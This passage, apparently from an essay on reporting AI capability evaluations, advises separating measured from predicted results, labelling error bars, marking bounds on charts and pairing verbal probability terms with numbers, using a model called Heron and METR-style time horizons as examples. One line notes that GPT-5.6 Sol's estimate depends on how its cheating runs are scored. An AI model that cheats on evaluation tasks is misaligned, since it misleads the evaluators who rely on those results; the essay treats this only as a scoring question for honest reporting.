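"Solves 60% of coding problems" could refer to the benchmark or to coding problems in general. The new version gives the count for the benchmark and a separate estimate for similar problems. It doesn't cover other kinds of coding problems because the benchmark had none.

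"Can work alone for four hours" contains several errors. Nobody gave Heron a four-hour task, so "can" presents a prediction as an observation. The phrase also omits the 50% success rate, which many readers would consider too low to justify "can". The four hours are the time a person would need for the task, which Heron might finish in twenty minutes.

The revision replaces "is unable to carry out a network attack" with the number of failed attempts and an upper limit on the success rate, because ten failures don't prove that the model can't do it. The limit applies only to the simulated network under the stated token budget.

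The revised forecast still gives 14 months but now includes the assumption behind it. The error in Heron's predicted horizon alone moves the date by more than half a year in either direction. The original wording, "within 14 months", could not convey this uncertainty because it reads as a deadline.

The verdict changed because Heron fails once the developer calculates the chance of exceeding the threshold and compares it with the guard band in its own policy. "Well below" seems fair when the estimate is 4 hours and the limit is 10, but the upper end of the range is 14 hours. The original paragraph would have let readers, and perhaps the developer's own managers, believe that the question was settled.

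### Charts

A chart can blur the distinction between measured and extrapolated results even when the text makes it clear. Filled marks can show measured results and hollow marks predicted ones. A fitted line can be solid across the range of the data and dashed outside it, with a separate dashed line for each alternative fit. A single line extended into next year would make the prediction look certain, but the spread among several lines shows how much it depends on the choice of equation.

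Every point on a chart of time horizons is a derived estimate, even for AI models that the evaluator tested thoroughly. Readers need to see the limit of the task suite, which the chart can show by shading the task lengths for which the suite has few or no tasks. If an estimate depends on a contested rule, as GPT-5.6 Sol's does on the scoring of cheating runs, the chart should show one mark per rule, side by side. Averaging the estimates would give a number that none of the rules supports.

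Charts should mark a bound with an arrow, because a dot at 16 hours is easier to mistake for an estimate of 16 hours than an arrow that starts there and points upwards. The caption should explain whether the bound is a statistical limit or, like METR's "at least 16 hours", the point where the evaluator stopped trusting the scale. Analysts who fit a trend to such data can use a censored regression, which uses the probability that the true value lies above each bound. Treating the bounds as measured results would pull the trend line down.

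Error bars have no standard meaning. METR's bars on time horizons are 95% intervals, and Epoch AI's bars on its index are 90% intervals. Murray and colleagues drew the middle half of their distribution of damage, and AISI's charts of attack steps show the lowest and highest runs. If errors follow a bell curve, a 95% bar is 2.9 times as long as a bar covering the middle half of the same distribution. A reader comparing two charts could easily mistake the less certain estimate for the more certain one.

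NIST sets a good example in its figure on GPQA-Diamond. In the caption, it identifies the bars as 95% confidence intervals and explains why those for generalized accuracy are longer. It also names the calculation behind each colour and warns that the simplest one gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. A separate panel shows the widths of the intervals, which makes the differences easy to see.

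A caption for a chart of time horizons could read:

> Filled circles show 50% time horizons from tasks we ran. Hollow circles show horizons we predicted from other benchmarks. Bars show 95% intervals, which cover the choice of tasks and runs for filled circles and prediction error for hollow circles. Arrows mark lower limits, where the AI model solved all our longest tasks. Dashed lines continue three fits past the last result, from March. No bar includes errors in the human completion times.

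### Objections to intervals and labels

An interval can make an estimate look better understood than it is. Readers may assume that an interval of 5 to 40 hours covers everything that could be wrong, when a different scoring rule or curve shape could move the estimate much further. This is an argument for printing no interval when such errors dominate.

One way to check whether analysis choices add more uncertainty than sampling is to treat the range of results across reasonable alternatives as a Type B error and compare it with the sampling error. METR's alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by up to about 35%. On the logarithmic scale, this range has a standard error of about 0.12, compared with 0.66 from sampling, so the published interval would hardly change if it included the choice of curve. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the three scoring rules gave horizons from 11.3 to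 over 270 hours. This range has a standard error of at least 0.92, which is larger than the 0.53 from sampling under METR's standard rule.

The objection is therefore weak for Opus 4.6 as far as the choice of curve is concerned, but strong for GPT-5.6 Sol. For an estimate like Sol's, the evaluator should give the estimates under each rule first, then the sampling intervals. Printing only "11.3 hours" without the intervals would suggest even more precision. The report still needs its list of omitted errors, because the check covers only the alternatives that somebody has tried.

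Reporting only raw counts carries the opposite risk. Most people who read "3 of 10 attempts" will remember a general success rate of about 30%, which the evaluator was careful not to claim.

This seems right to me about summaries, where most readers see the count. A summary can fix the problem by stating the wider claim that the data support, such as "3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a success rate between 7% and 65%". In a long table of results, one note above the table can serve the same purpose. Replacing the count with "30%" would be worse, because it would hide how few attempts there were.

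The complaint about clutter has some merit too. The rewritten paragraph on Heron is about five times as long as the original, and a reader who skips it learns nothing from its careful labels. But the length comes mostly from information that the original left out, and most of that can move to the body of the report or an appendix. Headings or a table column can carry the labels there. A summary can keep the distinction with ordinary verbs:

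> Heron passed 60% of runs on our coding problems and failed all ten attempts at the network attack. We predict, but did not measure, a time horizon of 4 hours (1.1 to 14), which implies a 7% chance that it exceeds our threshold.

This is about as long as the original, though it omits the forecast.

The numbers in brackets help readers interpret the verbal labels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues tested how people understood sentences from IPCC reports. Many placed "very likely" well below 90%, even when they could consult the definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought interpretations closer to the intended meaning.
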